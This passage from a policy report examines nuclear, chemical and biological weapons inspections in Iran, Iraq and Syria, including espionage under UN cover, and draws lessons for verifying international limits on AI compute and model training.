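### What inspectors can see now

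The agency's last good figures are from the day of the first attack, when it estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the full stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi has said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, if Iran chose to build them, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*.

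The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. By November 2026 nobody had verified it for 17 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, it probably survived the 2025 strikes. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the material, but the images don't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops in 2021. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the first attacks and which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

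Since the second war, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, but that nothing could replace access. In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under American threats of further attacks. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

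The strikes had mixed results as enforcement. They wrecked the plants that Iran would need to enrich much more uranium, and it has apparently not rebuilt them. But they also ended the inspections that had tracked its existing uranium. That stock might well be more dangerous than a smaller one in a known place.

### Iran's charge that inspectors helped its enemies

In June 2025, days before the first strikes, an Iranian intelligence source accused the IAEA of passing Tehran's confidential letters to Israel. The source also said the agency had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Iran said it had found proof in a captured archive of Israeli documents.

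The evidence Iran has published is weak. The files allegedly include records of contacts between Grossi and Israel's former representative to the agency, including a request for an immediate meeting in May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not take over the agency until 2019. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no apparent concrete evidence in the first batch, though JNS is a pro-Israel outlet. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported in *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* that nobody could independently verify the claims that came with a later release. Scientists' names could also have become public in other ways. For example, the Security Council put the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a public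 sanctions list in 2007, 13 years before his assassination.

Grossi rejects the accusation that his reports gave the United States a green light to attack, according to IMNA's *Grossi Denies Claims of Reporting Iranian Pursuit of Nuclear Arms*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that he has also accused Iran of spying on the agency, which says it has "conclusive evidence" that Iran collected and studied its confidential documents. In its November report, the agency offers to consider any legitimate concerns Iran has about safety and security when it carries out inspections.

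More recently, Iran has complained that the United States has access to what inspectors learn and could use it to choose targets, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. The claim about access is largely true and does not depend on a secret leak. In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to report on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. His reports go to the board and the Security Council, and the United States sits on both. Newspapers often have the confidential reports on the day the agency circulates them.

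There is no public evidence that Israel or the United States used inspectors' data to plan the strikes. Both have satellites and spies, and the locations of the main enrichment plants had been public for years. But the plants bombed in June 2025 included some that inspectors were visiting, which weakens the argument in The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) that openness is Iran's surest protection against attack. Iran may be using the danger as an excuse to hide its uranium, but the danger is real. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict Iran's resistance to inspections, since access that a state could tolerate in peacetime becomes much riskier once the countries that receive the reports have started to bomb it.

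### Which tools would carry over to AI

Politicians and AI executives have often discussed an "IAEA for AI". Krawec asks what the AI equivalent of each of 24 of the IAEA's tools would be and how feasible it is, leaving aside whether such a body should exist. The paper works through three of the tools in detail.

A database of public information is the easiest IAEA tool to copy. The IAEA's version automatically searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts spend up to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility as high.

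The voluntary reporting scheme gets a medium rating. States use it to tell the IAEA about trade and materials that their agreements do not cover, or to report more often than they must. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add their use of compute, known cases of misuse and the results of outside audits. Such additions would depend on the developers' goodwill, though Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might encourage them.

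The physical inventory, the itemised list of material that nuclear accounting starts from, gets the low rating. For AI, it would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, storage and networking equipment in each data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound but far off, because someone would need the power to make companies report.

These ratings reflect how soon somebody could start using a tool and give little indication of how much it would prove. The inventory seems the most valuable of the three. News reports and voluntary statements are useful to the IAEA largely because it can compare them with a compulsory declaration. A developer who wanted to hide a training run would be unlikely to announce it. Without an inventory, an AI database might show that a company had bought 50,000 chips, but nobody could tell whether that was more than it had declared.

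Even a perfect inventory of AI chips would prove less than one of plutonium. Inspectors could count the chips and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone had moved them, but they could not swab a chip to find out what it had computed. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and its declared work accounts for 6.5 million. The operator could say that the chips were idle for the other 700,000. Unlike missing plutonium, which must still be somewhere, unused chip-hours leave nothing for inspectors to find.

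The finished model is even harder to track. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less for inspectors to weigh, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and a single copy is enough to run the model wherever there are suitable chips. Sampling, which works so well for canisters, would be least effective when there is only one copy to find. If a forbidden copy is on one of 100 servers, inspectors who check 25 of them have a 25% chance of finding it, and they would have to check 91 to reach 91%.

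## Inspections in Iraq, 1991–2003: effective inspectors used for espionage

States can usually decide how much inspection to accept, but Iraq had little choice in 1991, after an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the formal ceasefire and set up an inspectorate with unprecedented powers. The inspectors got rid of many weapons, but American intelligence also used them as cover for espionage.

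### Any site, at any time

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declaration and oversee the destruction of the weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Monitoring would then continue indefinitely. Other states could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had met all these demands.

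Inspectors could enter any location without notice, question people, copy records, send samples abroad and photograph the country from the air, according to *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. These powers went well beyond those in the later Additional Protocol. UNSCOM also had helicopters and surveillance aircraft, and it eventually monitored more than 300 sites by camera.

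### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons, and denied any biological programme. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in June Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. Iraq had in fact kept back about two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Officials removed documents from declared sites and coached witnesses before interviews. They also moved containers of chemical production equipment around Baghdad until 1996.

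In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had held weapons back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. Destroying them without inspectors present was itself a breach, and it left inspectors almost unable to account for all the weapons. As in the accounting for plutonium, inspectors compared the number of weapons Iraq had before its war with Iran in the 1980s with the number it had used or destroyed, but these figures came from Iraq. In July 1998 UNSCOM found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). If the document was right, Iraq could have had about 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed.

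UNSCOM's biggest advance came after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents, which it said had been at a chicken farm. UNSCOM had already forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, but it now had to revise several of its favourable conclusions about Iraq's compliance.

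UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam. A panel of experts under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim put the number of chemical munitions at over 88,000 because it also counted those whose destruction UNSCOM had certified but not supervised. According to the panel's report, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a nuclear weapon.

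After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its head, Charles Duelfer, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman. He told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports. The group concluded that most of the chemical weapons were gone by the end of July 1991. It recovered a few old munitions and found no credible sign of new production, but it also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended.

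Iraq's 1992 account was therefore broadly true, and for much of the decade inspectors were looking for weapons that no longer existed. But their presence still restrained Iraq, which stopped its secret missile projects once monitoring was fully running and resumed banned missile work only after the inspectors had left, according to UNMOVIC. Without them, it would presumably have kept Al-Hakam as well.

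### An inspectorate on loan

UNSCOM started with about a dozen professional staff and depended on governments for aircraft, laboratories, satellite images and, until 1996, much of its money. In 1998 more than 40 of the 60 or so people in its New York office were on loan from member states. According to UNMOVIC's history, it was sometimes hard to show that staff on loan answered only to UNSCOM. National laboratories analysed UNSCOM's samples, and in some cases it had only one laboratory's result.

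Visiting inspectors assembled in Bahrain, at an office called Gateway on an American base. UNSCOM and some member states briefed them there, and they returned for debriefing after the inspection. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA for most of the 1990s, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that he had not thought this arrangement was a good idea. As early as 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington, until UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, stopped this.

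### Two eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM itself approved the first operation, and American officials confirmed it in January 1999. The fullest account is a Washington Post article that Klevnas reprinted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, suggested that Israeli intelligence lend the inspectors commercial radio scanners. Ekeus agreed the next year. Inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic and sent it to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The decoded messages helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid things, but they came too late for inspectors to catch anybody doing it.

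The security forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened for hidden weapons would also learn how to find Saddam. Ekeus says he told members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, instead of the full ones Israel had provided, and gave them only to Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus. The United States said it passed on everything relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not verify this, although the Americans let its officials look at raw material after it complained. American officials said the change was meant to protect inspectors from being caught with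 scanners, but Ritter said the United States wanted sole control. He had lost his own access to the intercepts, and he resigned that August, accusing the United States of undercutting UNSCOM by withholding intelligence.

The second operation is less certain. Gellman (1999), relying on documents and unnamed officials, reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had spied through UNSCOM's cameras without telling either chairman. From March 1996 the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages were useful to American war planners but had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that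 UNSCOM's staff would not interfere.

The State Department would neither confirm nor deny this. Ekeus did not believe it, reasonably objecting that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But officials who in January had flatly denied placing agents on UN teams declined to repeat the denial in March. Blix later told the Iraq Inquiry that some inspectors came from intelligence services and performed a "dual function". He said "this certainly happened", though he did not know how often. His evidence supports the claim that agents worked under UN cover but does not confirm the claim about the antennas.

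It is also unclear how the United States used what it collected. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported in January 1999 that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped gather intelligence for efforts to undermine Saddam. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, the Los Angeles Times reported that Annan had told his staff he knew nothing of the sort. American officials replied that the intelligence Washington kept had been of little value in its campaign against the Iraqi government, which does not deny that it was used. Other reports, which Arms Control Today summarised, said that the intercepts helped to choose targets for air strikes in December 1998, though none of this evidence proves it.

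Butler publicly denied that UNSCOM had spied for anybody. According to Gellman, Butler said in private that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story of the antennas was true.

### Why the helpers could cheat

UNSCOM could not decode Iraqi radio traffic itself, so it needed help from agencies whose governments had their own reasons for watching Saddam. Once the NSA ran the equipment and held the recordings, UNSCOM had to rely on the NSA's account of what they contained. If the story about the antennas is right, installing them did not even require UNSCOM's agreement, because it already trusted American technicians to maintain its cameras.

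American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely. The formula for deterring cheats also applies to this decision, although here the cheat was helping the verifier. The gain G was large, the chance of detection p was small, and the loss L was small because UNSCOM could not punish the United States and could not easily do without its help. Britain apparently learned of the operation only by chance, when it intercepted a message in which an Iranian agent speculated that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain asked the NSA about this in May 1997 but received no explanation.

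A new inspectorate for data centres could easily end up in the same position. If it borrowed its monitoring hardware and engineers from a leading AI power, it would need a way to check what else the hardware recorded.

### Did the spying end the inspections?

Inspections stopped three weeks before newspapers began reporting the espionage, which counts against the simplest version of the view that espionage destroyed a working inspection system. On 16 December 1998, after reporting that Iraq was obstructing his teams, Butler withdrew them ahead of four days of American and British bombing. Iraq did not expel them, as the media watchdog FAIR has pointed out, but it refused to let them back.

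The secret operations could have done damage before the press exposed them. Iraq had complained of espionage for years, and UNMOVIC lists fear of it among seven likely reasons for Iraq's concealment, without saying which mattered most. But Iraq was already hiding weapons in 1991, five years before the scanners arrived. It also wanted to protect its leadership and keep the means to rebuild.

Iraq had little reason to cooperate further in any case. The oil embargo would end only when the Council agreed that every task was complete, and any permanent member could block that decision. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the United States had refused to close the nuclear file, although he believed Britain had wanted to. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Iraq had little surplus to lose by ending the deal, because it had little hope of ever receiving any. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove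 that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare the country disarmed, but UNSCOM could do neither.

Iraq would therefore probably have broken with UNSCOM even if nobody had spied. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. According to the Inter Press Service, they hurt the US case at the UN, where France, Russia and China already wanted less aggressive monitoring. Iraq then went almost four years without inspections.

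### UNMOVIC and one-way intelligence

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix came to lead. France, Russia and China abstained. Almost all its staff, including inspectors on short contracts, worked for the UN, owed their duty to it alone and were paid from Iraqi oil sales under UN control. UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment and some of its own satellite images. At least two laboratories were to analyse each sample it sent abroad, and Iraq was to keep a portion. Inspectors travelled through Cyprus instead of the American base in Bahrain.

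A single office at UNMOVIC received intelligence from governments. It could ask them to clarify a tip, but UNMOVIC was not allowed to give them intelligence in return. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, called a complete ban on sharing shortsighted, arguing that a controlled exchange had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. This is a fair point, since an intelligence agency that never hears what inspectors found may keep sending them to the wrong places. But a government could also use that feedback to plan an attack.

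Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion. By late January UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had given access to every site, promptly in all but one case, but had not answered the questions about its old weapons. "It is not enough to open doors," he said, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* records that UNMOVIC found 14 empty chemical rocket warheads and 231 illegal missile engines. UNMOVIC also oversaw the destruction of about 65 al-Samoud missiles.

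Blix said after the war that British and American tips had led inspectors to anything in only three cases, and never to banned weapons, according to PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors*. This is weak evidence for or against the one-way rule, because the stockpiles the tips were meant to locate did not exist.

The redesign seems to have prevented a repeat of the UNSCOM scandal, but it did not make UNMOVIC secure. Shortly before the war, an American official showed Blix two photographs that Blix believed could only have come from UNMOVIC's office. He suspected that a staff member had leaked them or that someone had broken into the office's secure fax, according to MacAskill's *Blix I Was a Target Too*. Although UN contracts can make leaking a breach of duty, they cannot prevent a foreign agency from intercepting a fax.

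The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began within two days. The United States and Britain gave the threat of Iraq's weapons as their main reason. UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles, but it could not certify that there were none. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he himself had been suspicious, because he thought the Iraqis were good bookkeepers and their figures did not tally. More time would have let inspectors check more sites, but it could not have produced the records that Iraq never made when it hurriedly buried weapons in 1991. The United States and Britain also did not need the inspectors' agreement to go to war.

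## The chemical and biological weapons treaties: inspection that protects trade secrets

The Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspectors after a war. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, ordinary companies in dozens of countries let international inspectors into their factories in peacetime. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, also bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. Companies in both industries feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets, but only the CWC's negotiators found an arrangement that companies would support.

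### What companies declare

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states comply with the CWC. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have everyday industrial uses, so the treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use, and a member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

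Companies report plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals to their own government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. Large producers of unlisted organic chemicals must also report, because they could often convert their equipment to make weapons. Inspectors visit a sample of plants to check that each matches its declaration and is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025 they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted chemicals, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Members had declared more than 5,300 industrial sites by the early 2010s. At 200 inspections a year, visiting that many sites once would take about 27 years, though inspectors return more often to plants with riskier chemicals.

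The schedules determine what companies must report, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that somebody makes or uses as a weapon. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on the schedules. The OPCW's head at the time, Fernando Arias, replied that any toxin used this way would count as a chemical weapon.

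### How a factory keeps its secrets

Managed access, which the nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol also allows, draws heavily on trial inspections that Britain held at its own military sites in the 1980s. The CWC lists specific methods the host may use, including removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of showing them every one. A host that refuses access to something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

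Inspectors can limit chemical analysis in the same way. They carry an instrument that separates a sample into its components and compares them with a library of known chemicals. They can set its software to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so an inspector can learn that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning what it does contain.

Other rules protect the information inspectors gather. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. For years, OPCW documents even referred to one of the countries destroying chemical weapons only as "A State Party", although the press widely identified it as South Korea.

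These rules do not stop outsiders from stealing the information. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Arias told members in March 2026 that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous October.

### Why states joined

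The CWC gave companies a commercial reason to support it. From April 2000, member states could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members required a guarantee about their use. The main American chemical industry association warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

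The convention now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Trade limits probably helped to persuade states to join if they bought or sold many chemicals and had little use for chemical weapons, but Syria joined only under the threat of American air strikes. The end of the Cold War also helped by allowing long-stalled negotiations to finish, according to the National Defense University, a US military college.

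Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents and have destroyed all of it, according to India's treaty authority, NACWC. An American plant in Kentucky destroyed the last item, a sarin rocket, in July 2023. The United States and Russia had both missed the final deadline of 2012, but other members let them finish the work late rather than punish them.

This record of disarmament covers only what states declared. Britain said in November 2026 that Russian operatives had used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia denies this. If Britain is right, Russia kept or made a nerve agent outside the stockpile it destroyed under inspection.

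### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections are meant to deal with hidden weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The request must name the state, the point of entry, the site and the suspected breach, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority. Blocking an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, so a single powerful ally cannot protect a suspected state.

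The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours. The host could clean up a lot in those five days, although inspectors may watch the exits and some chemical traces are hard to remove.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty. One possible reason is that an accuser might have to reveal how it knew where to look. If inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim to be innocent. Governments may also fear that the country they accuse would request an inspection of them in return. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which may discourage other countries from accepting one.

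A more favourable explanation is that the threat alone deters cheating, or that states can settle their doubts more quietly. This is hard to test, but Syria is evidence against it. Inspectors knew from 2014 that Syria's declaration had gaps, and Syria kept hiding weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers using the procedure there, and the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more a first request will look like a grave accusation.

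### The treaty without inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value and the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, so the negotiators settled for a ban without verification. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

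Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. A few cells in a vial can grow into a large batch within days, so a state does not need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could count. Vaccine research may need the same microbes as a weapons program.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, but it soon expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The truth emerged largely after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

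American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and concluded that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' evasions. This suggests that inspecting biological sites can work, at least when inspectors know where to go. But later exchange visits broke down over access to Russian military laboratories. Russian teams' visits to plants of the American company Pfizer helped turn the drug industry against routine inspections.

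In 1995 BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would produce both objections if no acceptable level of access existed. The United States may also have had its own secrets to protect. That September the New York Times revealed that the US government had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same.

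BWC members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including its verification. The group decides by consensus, and at the end of 2024 it could not agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, which would be far less intrusive than inspections. In November 2026 the treaty had 189 members but still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban, AI Is Exposing The*). Members were still debating what the reforms should cover. Khotcholava (2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*) argues that the reforms must address attacks on agriculture and risks from AI.

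For now the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use of biological weapons. Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states have called for a review of the procedures for these investigations, which date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

### Is AI more like chemistry or biology?

The CWC shows that inspection is possible despite dual use, which is also a problem for AI. Chemical inspectors can work in a factory full of lawful products because they have a narrow question to answer, such as whether a tank contains sarin. A limit on the size of training runs would give AI inspectors a similarly narrow question, but a ban on models with dangerous capabilities would not, because no simple test can show everything a model can do.

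Biological facilities are hard to inspect partly because they can be small. This is less of a problem for AI for now, because the data centres that train frontier models are closer in size to a chemical plant than to a laboratory bench. But a trained model can be copied as easily as a microbe, and better algorithms could make it possible to train models at smaller sites.

Commercial secrets could be a greater obstacle to inspecting AI companies than they were to inspecting chemical plants. The recipe for a paint additive is valuable to a competitor but of little use to a foreign army, whereas an AI company's training methods might help a rival state build the system that the agreement is meant to restrain. Managed access would have to keep those methods from governments as well as competitors.

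The chemical trade rules may be easier to copy, and Forethought's plan already includes a similar penalty. A ban on selling advanced chips to non-members would pressure states that import them but would do much less to persuade the United States, which designs most of them.

### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, lost his job in April 2002 after a campaign by the United States. Members had unanimously reappointed him two years earlier. The United States accused him of mismanagement and ill-judged initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the CWC, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war. The timing fits his account, but the organisation also had serious financial problems, partly because members, including the United States, paid their contributions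 late.

An American motion against him failed in the Executive Council in March. The United States, which provided 22% of the budget, then called a special conference of all members. The members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, so the votes of about a third of the membership were enough to remove him.

In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that international officials need protection from removal for political reasons, and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term plus €50,000 in damages. The OPCW had to pay this, not the United States. By then his successor had been in the job for a year and the invasion of Iraq had taken place. A court can protect an inspectorate's independence much better if it can suspend a dismissal before the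 post is filled.

### What Syria destroyed and what it hid

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta area outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). Foreign ships carried them out of the country in 2014, in the middle of a civil war. The OPCW has confirmed that all these chemicals and the 27 production facilities Syria declared have been destroyed, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

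But Syria had not declared everything. Inspectors have reported 26 problems with its declaration since 2014, and 19 remain unresolved. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back. The inspectors now suspect more than 100 sites besides the 26 that Assad's government declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were the same types that attackers used in 2013 and 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

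Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked Syria to keep in place. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and they had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard.

### Naming the attackers

At first, the OPCW's investigators in Syria could report whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team with the UN named perpetrators from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW, where no state has a veto. By January 2026, the team had reported on seven attacks, blaming the Syrian air force for several and Islamic State for another.

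Its first report, in 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to put matters right, but Syria did nothing. In April 2021 members suspended its voting rights, a small penalty for a government accused of gassing its own people. The vote was 87 to 15, with Russia and China among those against, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

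The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, DW reported. As of May, Syria had not completed any of the steps originally required, but OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had allowed the Council to take the new government's progress into account. This seems reasonable, since those requirements had been meant for Assad and the new authorities were helping inspectors find what he had hidden.

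Russia has long called the Syrian investigations politicised. In 2017 it complained that investigators had not visited the town of Khan Sheikhoun or the air base from which the United States said the town had been attacked. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, reported that the OPCW was trying to arrange a safe visit to the town but considered the base irrelevant, because its investigators then had no mandate to say who was responsible. Russia later voted against giving them that mandate, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame.

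A more troubling complaint came from two former OPCW inspectors, who disputed its report on a 2018 attack in Douma that killed 43 people. Leaked documents suggested that managers had left out doubts about how the gas cylinders had got there. Arias replied that the two had played limited roles, lacked the later evidence and had broken their duty of confidentiality. Russia invited Bustani to speak in support of the dissenters at the Security Council in October 2020, but other members voted to stop him. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had probably dropped the cylinders. The weapons found in 2026 support the OPCW's older claim that Syria was deceiving it, though they do not settle what happened in Douma.

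The team's mandate still covers only Syria. The OPCW has confirmed the presence of CS, a riot-control gas banned as a method of warfare, in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, but it cannot identify who used it unless its members agree. Britain called for that step in November 2026. Arias told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations from Sudan's civil war.

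## INTERPOL and the Financial Action Task Force: global enforcement turned on dissidents

A government can misuse INTERPOL, the international police organisation, just by sending it a request, whereas American intelligence had to get its own people and equipment inside the inspections in Iraq to misuse them. INTERPOL's 196 member countries include both democracies and dictatorships, and their police act on one another's alerts. Governments have also misused the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing by citing them as grounds for restricting charities and campaign groups at home. Neither body can arrest anyone or close a charity itself, so these steps are taken by its members.

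### How an alert reaches a border guard

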